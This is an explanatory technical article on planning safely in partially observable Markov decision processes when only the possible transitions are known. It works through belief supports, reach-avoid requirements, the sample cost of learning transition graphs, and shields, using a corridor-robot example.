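# Planning safely when only the possible transitions of a system are known

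## Background: acting under uncertainty without seeing the state

Planning under uncertainty is the study of how an agent, such as a robot or a control program, should act when it cannot predict exactly what its actions will do. The usual mathematical models assign a probability to every outcome of every action. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call exact knowledge of these probabilities "often prohibitive in practice", since estimates from data can be wrong. However, engineers often know which outcomes are possible. For example, they know that a wheeled robot may slip and stay where it is, and that it will not pass through a wall, before they have measured how often it slips. A partial model records the possible outcomes without their probabilities. For certain strict safety requirements, this is enough to plan with, even when the agent cannot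 tell exactly which state the system is in.

In a small example, a robot moves along a corridor with five places in a row: a pit, places 1, 2 and 3, and a charging dock. The robot starts in place 1 or place 2. The action "right" moves it one place towards the dock with probability p and otherwise leaves it where it is. "Left" does the same towards the pit, and "wait" leaves the robot where it is. Places 1, 2 and 3 look identical to the robot, and it recognises the pit and the dock only on entering them. The pit is bad, the dock is the goal, and the robot cannot leave either one.

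### Markov decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a system whose state the agent can see. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the system moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to one. In the corridor, the states are the five places, P(2 | 1, right) is p, and P(1 | 1, right) is 1 − p. A single-player board game with dice works the same way, since the player picks a move and the roll determines where the piece lands.

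Under the Markov assumption, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so knowing earlier states would not change the probabilities (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*). A modeller can often satisfy this assumption by including more information in the state. For example, if the robot slips more when its battery is low, the state should include the battery level.

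Most uses of MDPs also include a reward for each state and action, and the agent tries to maximise the expected total. A discount factor between 0 and 1 often reduces the weight of later rewards. The safety requirements defined later do not need rewards.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, as Suilen and colleagues define it, a policy takes the sequence of states and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over actions, so it can use memory and choose at random. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic policy always picks a single action. Fixing a policy leaves the agent no choices, so the MDP becomes a purely random process in which an event such as "the robot enters the pit at some point" has a definite probability. When the agent can see the state, some memoryless, deterministic policy does as well as any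 other for many objectives, but this is no longer true when the state is hidden.

### When the agent cannot see the state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) described the general framework, and Kaelbling and colleagues later connected the work that followed in operations research to artificial intelligence. A POMDP adds to an MDP a finite set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses a simpler version in which every state has exactly one observation. This loses little generality, because a modeller can convert the probabilistic version into the simpler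 one with only a polynomial increase in size. The corridor has this simpler form, with the observations "pit", "corridor" and "dock", and places 1, 2 and 3 all have the observation "corridor".

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot in a large office building. Its moves sometimes overshoot, and its sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction. It might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but have no idea which floor. If it chose its action from the latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Choosing randomly helps somewhat, because the robot then sometimes behaves differently in those places. To act well in general, it has to remember what it has done and seen.

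A policy for a POMDP therefore maps the history of observations and actions to a distribution over actions. If two runs produce the same history, the policy must give the same distribution for both, even if the true states differed throughout. In the corridor, a policy can prescribe "left" in place 3 and "right" in place 1 only if the robot's past actions and observations differ between the two cases.

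An agent that cannot see the state may also act to gain information. The office robot may stop to read a sign, which brings it no closer to its goal but narrows down where it is. The POMDP framework does not treat such actions separately, since any action can both change the state and reveal something about it. Kaelbling and colleagues mention a robot that drives forward, crashes, and learns that it was in a dead end. The corridor robot can similarly learn that it was in place 1 by moving left into the pit, but a safe policy has to do without that information.

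### Beliefs and how to update them

Remembering the entire history is cumbersome, so an agent can summarize it as a belief, which is the probability distribution over states given everything the agent has done and seen. A walker in fog who thinks "this is probably the second bridge, but it could be the first" holds a rough belief. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has computed it correctly, the rest of the history adds no information about the current state. A policy can therefore take the belief as its input instead of the history. A POMDP can then be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs, with the drawback that there are infinitely many of them.

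Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then sees observation z. When each state shows a single observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ as

b′(s′) = (1/N) · Σₛ b(s) · P(s′ | s, a) if s′ shows z, and b′(s′) = 0 otherwise.

The sum runs over all states s the agent may have been in. N is the probability of seeing z after action a, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) splits this computation into a prediction step and a correction step. Prediction moves the probability of each state along that state's transitions. Correction removes the states that the new observation rules out and scales up the rest.

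Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with four cells in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. The actions "east" and "west" succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise move the robot the opposite way. A robot that runs into the end of the row stays in its cell. The robot starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. After it moves east, prediction gives probabilities of about 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells. The robot does not see the goal, so correction sets the third cell's probability to zero and rescales the others, which gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The last cell is now by far the most probable, even though all the cells the robot has seen look alike. Cell 1 is still possible because every move can fail.

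Suppose the robot in the corridor with the pit starts in place 1 or 2 with equal probability, goes right and sees "corridor". Its new belief is (1 − p)/2 for place 1, 1/2 for place 2 and p/2 for place 3. These probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 if p is 0.8, and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 if p is 0.5. An engineer who does not know p cannot compute the belief, but the places with positive probability are 1, 2 and 3 in both cases. This set is called the belief support, and the agent can update it knowing only which transitions are possible.

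### Avoid and reach-avoid requirements

An agent that maximises expected reward may accept a small chance of disaster if the rest of the plan pays well enough. Where that is unacceptable, the designer can state safety as a requirement that the policy has to meet whatever the reward. The avoid requirement demands that the system enter bad states with probability zero. The reach-avoid requirement demands in addition that it reach a goal state with probability one. Written out for a policy π that starts from belief b, the two conditions are

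Pr(π enters a bad state from b) = 0 and Pr(π reaches a goal state from b) = 1.

Junges and colleagues call a policy "winning from b" if it meets both conditions, and they call the belief b "winning" if such a policy exists. Neither condition has a deadline. The second condition matters because the first is sometimes easy to meet without doing anything useful. For example, a robot that waits forever in the corridor never falls into the pit, but it also never charges its battery.

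Reaching a goal "with probability one", or almost surely, is slightly weaker than reaching it on every run. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, illustrate the difference with a two-state process. At each step it stays in the first state with probability 1/2 and moves to the goal with probability 1/2. The probability that it has arrived within n steps is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which tends to one as n grows, so the process reaches the goal almost surely. However, one infinite run stays in the first state forever. Each step of that run is possible, but the run as a whole has probability zero. If the process stays put with probability 3/4 instead, it takes longer on average to arrive, but the limit is still one. The same holds for a robot that knows it is in place 3 of the corridor and keeps choosing "right",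 since its wheels could slip every time.

Contingent planning, a neighbouring branch of the field, requires a plan to succeed on every run. It treats chance as an opponent that could make the wheels slip at every attempt, so by that standard the robot in place 3 has no plan that reaches the dock. The almost-sure standard is less strict because it relies on the fact that an outcome with a fixed positive probability will eventually occur, given endless opportunities. This seems the more sensible standard for a robot with slippery wheels, provided the slips really are random. A permanently broken wheel makes it a different system, and a model that omits that possibility is wrong about what can happen.

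For the avoid requirement, the two standards agree, because a policy enters the pit with probability zero exactly when it permits no run into the pit. A run that enters the pit does so after a finite number of steps, and the probability of those steps is the product of the probabilities of the actions chosen and of the transitions that followed. If each factor is positive, so is the product, so a policy that permits even one such run enters the pit with positive probability. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) records this equivalence for MDPs, and *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) notes it for games in which a player sees only part of the state.

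### Why learning by trial causes harm

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, distinguishes planning, which computes a solution from a known model, from learning, in which the model is unknown and the agent must approximate a solution from experience. In reinforcement learning, a form of learning in this sense, the agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually chooses what has worked more often. To discover anything new, it must sometimes take actions whose value is still unknown. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple scheme called ε-greedy, in which the agent usually takes the best action found so far but takes a random one with probability ε. It also notes that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world to learn.

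In the corridor, suppose ε is 0.1, p is 0.8, and the agent has already come to prefer "right". In place 1 it picks "left" at random with probability 0.1/3, and the move succeeds with probability 0.8, so it has about a 2.7% chance of falling into the pit on every step it spends there. An agent with no experience is worse off because it has no reason yet to prefer "right". *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that every interaction is exploratory when the agent is unsure how the system will respond, so any action may cause a catastrophic failure.

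Liaw and Plaut (2025) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all learning theory assumes the agent can recover from any error, for example because rewards are bounded and the environment resets after each episode, or because every state is reachable from every other. But a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving better afterwards, and a robot in the pit cannot climb out. Liaw and Plaut also describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a thought experiment in which one action has an unboundedly good reward, another has an unboundedly bad one, and the agent can only guess which is which. An agent that must never make a catastrophic mistake therefore needs prior knowledge or help, such as a safety constraint given in advance, a fallback action that is always safe, or a mentor to ask. A list of the possible transitions is another kind of prior knowledge.

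### The transition graph and partial models

The transition graph of a system is the record of which states can follow which state under which action. It has an arrow labelled a from s to s′ exactly when P(s′ | s, a) is greater than zero. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the corridor has the following graph, in which each entry lists the places where the robot may be after one step:

| Robot is in | left | wait | right |
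|---|---|---|---|
| pit | pit | pit | pit |
| 1 | pit, 1 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | 3, dock |
| dock | dock | dock | dock |

A partial model consists of such a graph together with the states, actions and observations. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) justifies using partial models on the grounds that precise models require large amounts of data or expert knowledge, whereas the limitations that make a system uncertain are often familiar. In the corridor example, the modeller has to know that the wheels can slip, but not how often they do.

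A partial model can still be wrong about the graph. To describe how it can differ from the true system, we write P for the true transition function and P′ for the modelled one. The positive values of P′ are arbitrary placeholders, so only whether a value is zero or positive matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) defines two relations between P and P′, assuming that the model has the correct states, actions and observations.

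In an exact-graph model, which they call "graph-preserving", the possible transitions are exactly those of the true system. For all states s and s′ and every action a,

P(s′ | s, a) > 0 if and only if P′(s′ | s, a) > 0.

The table above is an exact-graph model of both a corridor with p = 0.8 and one with p = 0.01, although a robot would fare very differently in the two.

An overapproximating model contains every true transition and perhaps others, so the condition runs in one direction only:

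if P(s′ | s, a) > 0, then P′(s′ | s, a) > 0.

An extra transition is one that is in the model but not in the true system, so P is zero and P′ is positive. An exact-graph model is an overapproximating model without extra transitions. Suppose an engineer fears that the robot may overshoot and lists place 3 as a possible result of "right" in place 1. If the robot never overshoots, that entry is extra. Extra transitions can also occur when a system is more reliable than its designers assumed. If p is 1, the wheels never slip, and the table's entries for staying put after "left" or "right" in places 1, 2 and 3 are extra. Carr, Junges and colleagues show that reach-avoid guarantees carry over to the true system from an exact-graph model, and that avoid guarantees carry over from any overapproximating model.

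The opposite error is a missing transition, one that is in the true system but not in the model, so that P is positive and P′ is zero. For example, the floor might slope near the pit, so that a robot waiting in place 1 occasionally rolls in. The table lists place 1 as the only result of waiting there, so a planner relying on it would treat waiting as harmless. A model with a missing transition is neither exact nor overapproximating, even if it has extra transitions elsewhere. An engineer who is unsure whether a transition is possible can include it, risking an extra transition to avoid a missing one.

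## What it takes to learn probabilities, and what it takes to learn which transitions are possible

An engineer can run a system many times, count the transitions, and use the counts to estimate the transition probabilities or simply list the transitions that occurred. The list takes far fewer runs, but without a further assumption, no number of runs can show that it is complete. Engineers can also derive a list from the system's rules, program code or physics, without running the system.

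### Why precise probabilities are costly

A transition function for |S| states and |A| actions has |S|²|A| entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The corridor has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75, and a robot on a grid of 1,000 cells with four actions has four million. In practice, most entries are zero. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, point out that when each action has only a few possible successors, the memory for a learned model grows with |S||A| instead. With at most three successors per action, at most 12,000 of the grid's entries can be nonzero. But to get this reduction, the engineer has to know or discover which entries are zero, which amounts to having the transition graph. In the corridor, the graph leaves 21 positive entries. Since the probabilities for each state and action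 add up to one, the engineer then has to measure only six numbers, or just one if the wheels slip equally often everywhere.

Small errors in the estimated probabilities also add up over time. Total variation measures the error for one state and action as the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true system give to any set of next states. Suppose this error is at most e for every state and action. Suppose also that the model and the system start in the same state and follow the same policy, with their random draws coordinated so that both move to the same state as often as possible. They then separate with probability at most e at each step, and so with probability at most He over H steps. Until they separate, either both have failed or neither has, so their probabilities of failing within H steps differ by at most He.

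The actual error can come close to this bound. Suppose the model omits the sloping floor, on which a robot waiting in place 1 rolls into the pit with probability 0.0001 per step. Over 1,000 steps the true probability of falling in is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and the bound is 10%. The engineer would need e to be 0.00001 to be sure from the bound alone that the error over 1,000 steps is at most one percentage point. Measuring a slip probability that precisely, when p is 0.8, takes about six billion trials. The bound describes the worst case, and most errors matter much less. But when there is no deadline the bound guarantees nothing, because a robot that waits in place 1 forever on the sloping floor eventually falls in with probability one.

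### Seeing an event once and measuring how often it happens

Suppose instead that the robot rolls into the pit with probability 0.001 per step. The probability that this never happens in n trials is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000. An engineer who runs 3,000 trials therefore has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and one sighting is enough to add the transition to the graph.

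Estimating the probability to within 10% takes many more trials. If the event occurs x times, chance makes the count vary by roughly √x, so with 95% confidence the relative error is at most about 1.96/√x. For this to be 0.1, x must be about 384, which takes about 384,000 trials, 128 times as many as for a single sighting. Both numbers of trials grow in inverse proportion to the event's probability, so the ratio is about the same for any rare event. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of trials.

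An engineer can bound the probability of an event that has not occurred in n independent trials. If the event has probability q, the chance of not seeing it in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Excluding values of q that make this chance less than 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence, since ln 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is about 0.001 after 3,000 trials without the event and 0.0001 after 30,000.

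These calculations assume that the engineer fixes the number of trials in advance. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found that much of the earlier work on statistical model checking, which draws conclusions about a system from sampled runs, breaks this condition. Typical algorithms compute intervals for the probabilities, collect more data if the intervals are too wide, and repeat, using the full allowed error probability in every round. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right", and they show that it invalidates the published correctness proofs. Their alternative uses confidence sequences, intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once with the stated confidence, and needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best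 tool.

Learning probabilities took so many samples partly because the statistics were crude. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) calls the number of samples required by older guarantees "astronomic" even for a handful of states. Ashok and colleagues describe an algorithm that, on a system with 12 states, would have to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update. Their own algorithm often gave reasonably precise results within minutes. However, better statistics cannot make a rare event happen sooner, so a single sighting still takes 3,000 trials.

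### Test-driving self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did similar calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is about 3 divided by the human rate. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a rate of this size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of success, would take over 11 billion miles.

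At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. The report concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and also needed other methods, such as simulation and scenario tests.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND and others had used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection has little force against the figures above, because Kalra and Paddock use the normal approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures, and they derive the 275 million miles from the binomial distribution.

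The mileage has since grown about two-hundredfold. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the threshold from 2016, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. By the same method, one death would raise it to about 435 million miles and two deaths to about 580 million. Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. Its cars had 0.01 such crashes per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The mileage is ample for these more common events, and a difference this large takes far fewer miles to detect than the 20% improvement that Kalra and Paddock considered.

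An engineer can include a fatal crash in a self-driving car's transition graph without any test driving, because everyone already knows that cars can crash.

### Why samples cannot show that a transition is impossible

One observation shows that a transition is possible, if the engineer recorded the states correctly. But never having observed a transition does not show that it is impossible. If a robot has waited in place 1 for 30,000 steps without moving, its probability of rolling into the pit could still be 0.00005. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin, where the probability of eventually getting heads is one if heads has any chance at all and zero otherwise. Any finite series of tails is compatible with both.

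They call a system a white box if the analyst knows its exact probabilities, a grey box if the analyst knows only which transitions are possible, and a black box if the analyst knows neither. An exact-graph model turns a black box into a grey one. They note that finite samples from a black box cannot in general support any guarantee about whether the system ever reaches a given state, because an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability could always exist.

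The usual remedy is to assume that every transition has probability either zero or at least some minimum p_min. A possible transition is then unlikely to stay unseen for long. If the engineer samples its state and action n times, the probability of never seeing it is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ.

To learn a whole graph, the engineer has to find every transition of every state-action pair. Suppose there are m pairs. Since the probabilities for each pair add up to one, a pair has at most 1/p_min successors, so the system has at most m/p_min transitions. Adding up the chances of missing each one gives

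Pr(at least one transition is missed) ≤ (m / p_min) · (1 − p_min)ⁿ ≤ (m / p_min) · e^(−n · p_min).

This is at most δ, the error that the engineer is willing to accept, if

n ≥ (1 / p_min) · ln(m / (p_min · δ)).

With 1,000 pairs, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 2,000,000, or about 14.5. About 1,450 samples per pair are therefore enough, or 1.45 million in total. The following table compares this with the cost of estimating a probability, both at 95% confidence:

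| p_min | Samples per pair to find all transitions of 1,000 pairs | Samples to estimate one transition of probability p_min to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 122 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 1,450 | 38,000 |
| 0.001 | 16,800 | 384,000 |
| 0.0001 | 191,000 | 3.84 million |

The middle column covers all the transitions jointly, whereas the last covers only one. The number of samples needed per pair grows slowly with the size of the system. With p_min = 0.01, it rises from 1,450 to about 2,140 for a million pairs. A smaller p_min increases it much more, since dividing p_min by ten multiplies the number of samples by more than ten.

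If the engineer records the states correctly, a graph learned this way has no extra transitions, because it contains only what the engineer saw. The remaining 5% is the risk of a missing transition, which is the more dangerous error. For a black box, Kueffner and colleagues suggest using part of the permitted error to learn the graph and the rest to estimate the probabilities. An analyst who tolerates 5% in total might use one percentage point for the graph and four for the probabilities.

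The calculation also assumes that the engineer can sample every pair often enough. This is easy if the engineer can place the robot anywhere. If every run starts from the same state, sampling rarely visited pairs may take many more steps, and a fixed set of old records may lack some pairs entirely. Hidden states are also a problem, because the corridor robot's own log repeats the observation "corridor", so the engineer cannot tell from it which place a transition started from. Someone has to observe the true state during the tests, for example with a camera above the corridor.

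### How far the p_min assumption can be trusted

p_min must come from a source other than the samples. Ashok and colleagues consider knowing it a relatively light assumption in many realistic settings. In chemistry, for example, researchers typically know bounds on reaction rates. For models in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, an analyst can read a lower bound off the code without building the full set of states. But the analyst can usually also work out the possible transitions from the code, so sampling is mainly useful there when the system is too large to explore completely.

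For wheels and floors, p_min is harder to justify, because nothing about a wheel rules out an outcome with probability 0.001. If the engineer has assumed a p_min of 0.01 and taken 1,450 samples, the chance of never having seen such an outcome is 0.999¹⁴⁵⁰, or about 23%. For an outcome with probability 0.0001, the chance is about 87%. The engineer can't safely ignore outcomes rarer than p_min, because a fall with probability 0.001 per step has a 63% chance of happening within 1,000 steps.

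Samples are also evidence only about the system that produced them. If a tyre wears down or someone polishes the floor, the robot may gain a transition that could not have occurred in any earlier run, and the calculation above does not apply to it. The same problem arises when a system moves to a new environment. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), Waymo's vehicles drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall. Its hundreds of millions of miles of driving therefore provide little evidence about what can happen to its cars in snow.

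Simulators are a common source of data because a simulated robot can fall without being damaged. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume data from past runs or a simulator. They warn that single-number estimates from such data contain statistical errors that undermine safety guarantees, so they learn sets of probabilities instead. These sets account for the error from having few samples, but not the error from a wrong simulator. If the programmer left out the sloping floor, the simulated robot will never roll into the pit, no matter how many steps are run. Engineers who have the simulator's code may learn more about its transitions by reading the code than by running it.

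### Estimating how much remains unseen

Another way to handle incomplete lists, without using p_min, is to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all outcomes that have not yet occurred in the sample. I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. An outcome seen only once would have been new if its sample had come last, so the share of such samples indicates how often the next sample will be new.

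Suppose the robot goes right from place 1 in 1,000 test runs. It reaches place 2 in 795 runs and stays in place 1 in 202. In the other three runs, it overshoots into place 3 once, gets wedged against the wall once and tips over once. The estimate is 3/1,000, so the next run has about a 0.3% chance of producing an outcome not yet on the list, and the engineer should keep testing.

An estimate of zero is less informative. If all 1,000 runs end in place 1 or place 2, hundreds of times each, no outcome has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero. An outcome with probability 0.001 would still go unseen in 37% of such series. Even a correct value can be too large for a long task, since a missing mass of 0.3% at each step could mean an almost 26% chance of meeting an unseen outcome over 100 steps. The estimate is therefore useful for deciding when to continue sampling, but it cannot establish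 that a bad transition has probability zero.

### Learning forbidden actions from past catastrophes

Sampling has another drawback when some states are bad. To observe a transition into the pit, somebody has to let the robot fall in. If p is 0.8, 1,450 samples of "left" in place 1 involve about 1,160 falls. Kueffner and colleagues state that their method explicitly explores unsafe states. That is acceptable in a simulator or on a padded test track, but not in ordinary use.

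Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, study an agent that may make each catastrophic mistake once but must never repeat it. Their method learns a table of catastrophic state-action pairs rather than a transition graph. Once a pair has turned out to be catastrophic, it goes in the table and the agent may not choose it again. In the corridor, the table would eventually contain "left" in place 1, but only after the agent had made at least one mistake.

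The method rests on three assumptions that Shperberg and colleagues call strong. The states must be discrete, because in a continuous system the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. The catastrophic pairs must be few enough to store. Most importantly, the agent must learn that an action was a mistake as soon as it takes it. This can be hard because the fatal action may come long before the damage. They give the example of a chain of states in which every action leads one step closer to disaster. The mistake was entering the chain, not taking the last action, because by then nothing could have prevented the disaster. Random outcomes make the mistake even harder to identify, because the same action may cause harm only occasionally. They suggest that it could be identified by running a simulator backwards or by consulting experts, as in aviation accident investigations.

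Shperberg and colleagues tested the table on LavaGrid, a small simulated grid in which an agent walks to a goal and some tiles may contain lava. About 94% of episodes have no lava, but there are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements, most of them extremely rare. The agent cannot see the lava. It receives only a code for the current arrangement, and the rarest arrangements share one code. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, while stepping into lava gives a penalty of 1,000 and ends the episode. They added the table to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with plain PPO and several algorithms designed for safe learning.

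Averaged over five runs, the agent with the table quickly converged to the best policy and was the only one to do so. It never repeated a mistake, whereas every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. Only two agents made fewer mistakes overall, and they did so by hardly moving. Plain PPO mostly learned to stand still too, probably because it kept being punished for the same errors. When ten agents shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than with separate tables and made fewer mistakes as a group.

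Sharing the table reduces the number of failures, because a fleet then makes each mistake once instead of once per agent. However, the table does not protect against mistakes that no agent has made yet, and if rare situations are numerous, there may always be more of these. Shperberg and colleagues mention training a classifier that would recognise similar mistakes in advance, but such a classifier could also miss a mistake that has already been made. The approach suits settings in which a single failure is tolerable. It cannot meet the avoid requirement during learning, since the agent has to enter bad states to fill the table.

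### Transitions from rules, code and physical limits

Engineers who know how a system works can work out its possible transitions without learning them from observations. The rules of a board game determine which positions can follow a roll of the dice, whether or not the dice are fair. In a communication protocol, a message may arrive or get lost, and the program specifies what each side does in either case. A tool can build the graph of transitions by starting from the initial state, following every branch of the program that could occur by chance, and repeating this for each new state until it finds no more.

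A short rule can replace many measurements. Carr and colleagues use a grid in which each move takes the agent one or two cells, depending on whether it slips. The slip probability is 0.1, but the rule "one or two cells" is enough to draw the graph without knowing that number.

Physical limits provide such rules for machines. If a robot's top speed is half a metre per second and it chooses an action every two seconds, it cannot travel more than one metre per action under its own power. A boat's engineer might know the strongest current in a harbour, and therefore how far the boat can drift. A generous limit adds extra transitions, but a limit that is too tight can leave out possible ones. For example, if people sometimes push the robot, it may move more than one metre per action. Such limits are easier to review than a value for p_min, because an engineer can check a motor's specification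 or ask whether anyone can push the robot.

### From continuous motion to a finite graph

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a real robot has infinitely many states. To get a finite graph, an engineer can divide these states into cells and treat each cell as one state of the model. For each cell and action, the engineer computes a region that encloses every point the system could reach in one step, and draws an arrow to every cell this region touches.

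Suppose the corridor is five metres long and x is the robot's position in metres. The pit covers the first metre, places 1, 2 and 3 cover the next three, and the dock covers the last. "Right" moves the robot 0.8 metres, with an error w of at most 0.2 metres in either direction:

x′ = x + 0.8 + w, with −0.2 ≤ w ≤ 0.2.

In place 1, x is at least 1 and less than 2, so the new position is at least 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 and less than 2 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 3.0. This interval overlaps places 1 and 2, which are exactly the entries in the corridor's table. The same calculation gives the other entries for "right" and, with the sign reversed, those for "left". If the error can be as large as 0.3 metres, the interval runs from 1.5 to 3.1 and includes part of place 3, so the engineer has to add an overshoot to the graph.

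The calculation uses no probabilities for w. Once the engineer has divided the corridor into cells, there is no single probability of staying in place 1, because the probability depends on where in place 1 the robot stands. From x = 1.9, "right" always takes the robot into place 2, while from x = 1.1 it often leaves the robot in place 1. The set of possible successors is still well defined for the whole cell.

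The resulting graph may allow behaviour that the real robot cannot produce. Since every move to the right covers at least 0.6 metres, the robot leaves place 1 after at most two moves, but the graph allows it to stay there for any number of moves. Smaller cells reduce this mismatch but make the model larger. With ten cells per dimension, a position along a line needs 10 states, while a six-dimensional system, such as a drone described by its position and velocity in space, needs a million.

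*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2017) gives a condition under which a controller designed for the cells also works for the continuous system. For every point x in a cell q and every action the model allows in q, the real system must allow that action at x, and the model must list as a successor of q every cell that contains a point reachable from x by that action. If this condition holds, the controller needs only the system's current cell as input. The corridor calculation satisfies the condition for "right" because the interval contains the result for every x in the cell and every permitted w.

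For more complicated motion, engineers can compute enclosing regions with interval arithmetic, which carries lower and upper limits through each step of a formula. If they have no formula, they can combine measurements with a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that two starting points a distance d apart lead to error-free end points at most L · d apart.

Suppose L is 1 and a robot that starts in the middle of place 1, at x = 1.5, goes right and stops at 2.4. With an error of at most 0.2, its error-free end point lies between 2.2 and 2.6. Every other point in place 1 is at most 0.5 metres from the middle, so the error-free end points for all of place 1 lie between 1.7 and 3.1. The error of a future move widens this interval to between 1.5 and 3.3. One measurement therefore gives a complete list of successors, places 1, 2 and 3, although place 3 is an extra transition if the motion follows the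 formula above. Measurements at more starting points can narrow the interval.

Like p_min, the bound L lets the engineer draw conclusions about cases that nobody has sampled. Measurements can refute a proposed value of L but cannot confirm it. For example, a narrow patch of ice between two measured starting points could send the robot much further than L allows, and tests on either side of the patch would not reveal it.

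## Tracking the possible states and finding where safety can be guaranteed

An agent with a transition graph can list the states it may be in and update the list after every action. To act safely, it also needs to know which lists still leave it a safe way to continue. Engineers can work this out before the agent starts, because a system with finitely many states has only finitely many possible lists.

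### Updating the belief support

Suppose the agent's belief support is B, it takes action a and then sees observation z. The new belief support is

B′ = { s′ : s′ can produce z, and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B }.

The agent collects every state that could follow from a state in B, its current set of possible states, then drops those that could not have produced the observation z. This agrees with Bayes' rule because the sum in that rule has no negative terms, so it is positive exactly when some state in B can lead to the next state s′.

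The corridor robot starts with the support {1, 2}, which becomes {1, 2, 3} after its first move to the right. If it moves right again, it could be in any of the same three places or at the dock. The robot recognises the dock, so its support becomes {dock} if it has arrived and stays {1, 2, 3} if it has not.

Observations can also shrink a support. Suppose the dock has a lamp that the robot's camera sometimes picks up from place 3 but never from places 1 and 2. Seeing the lamp reduces {1, 2, 3} to {3}. Not seeing it leaves the support unchanged, because the camera can miss the lamp from place 3. The engineer has to know which observations each state can produce, but not how often it produces them.

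A support does not distinguish likely states from unlikely ones. If p is 0.8, the chance that a robot in place 1 fails to move right ten times in a row is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. Place 1 still stays in the support, because ten failures in a row are possible.

Carr and colleagues call the component that performs this update a state estimator. They point out that it cannot make an agent safe by itself, because it covers only what has already happened, not what an action may lead to.

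### The origin of the method in games

The same idea appears in the theory of games in which players see only part of the position. *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984) gives algorithms for deciding the outcome of games in which each player keeps some parts of the position private. Chatterjee and colleagues (2007) call the set of possible states the player's knowledge, and turn the original game into one whose positions are these sets. The player always knows its own set, so nothing is hidden in the new game and standard methods can solve it. Reif had used a similar construction for safety objectives, and Chatterjee and colleagues extended it to other objectives.

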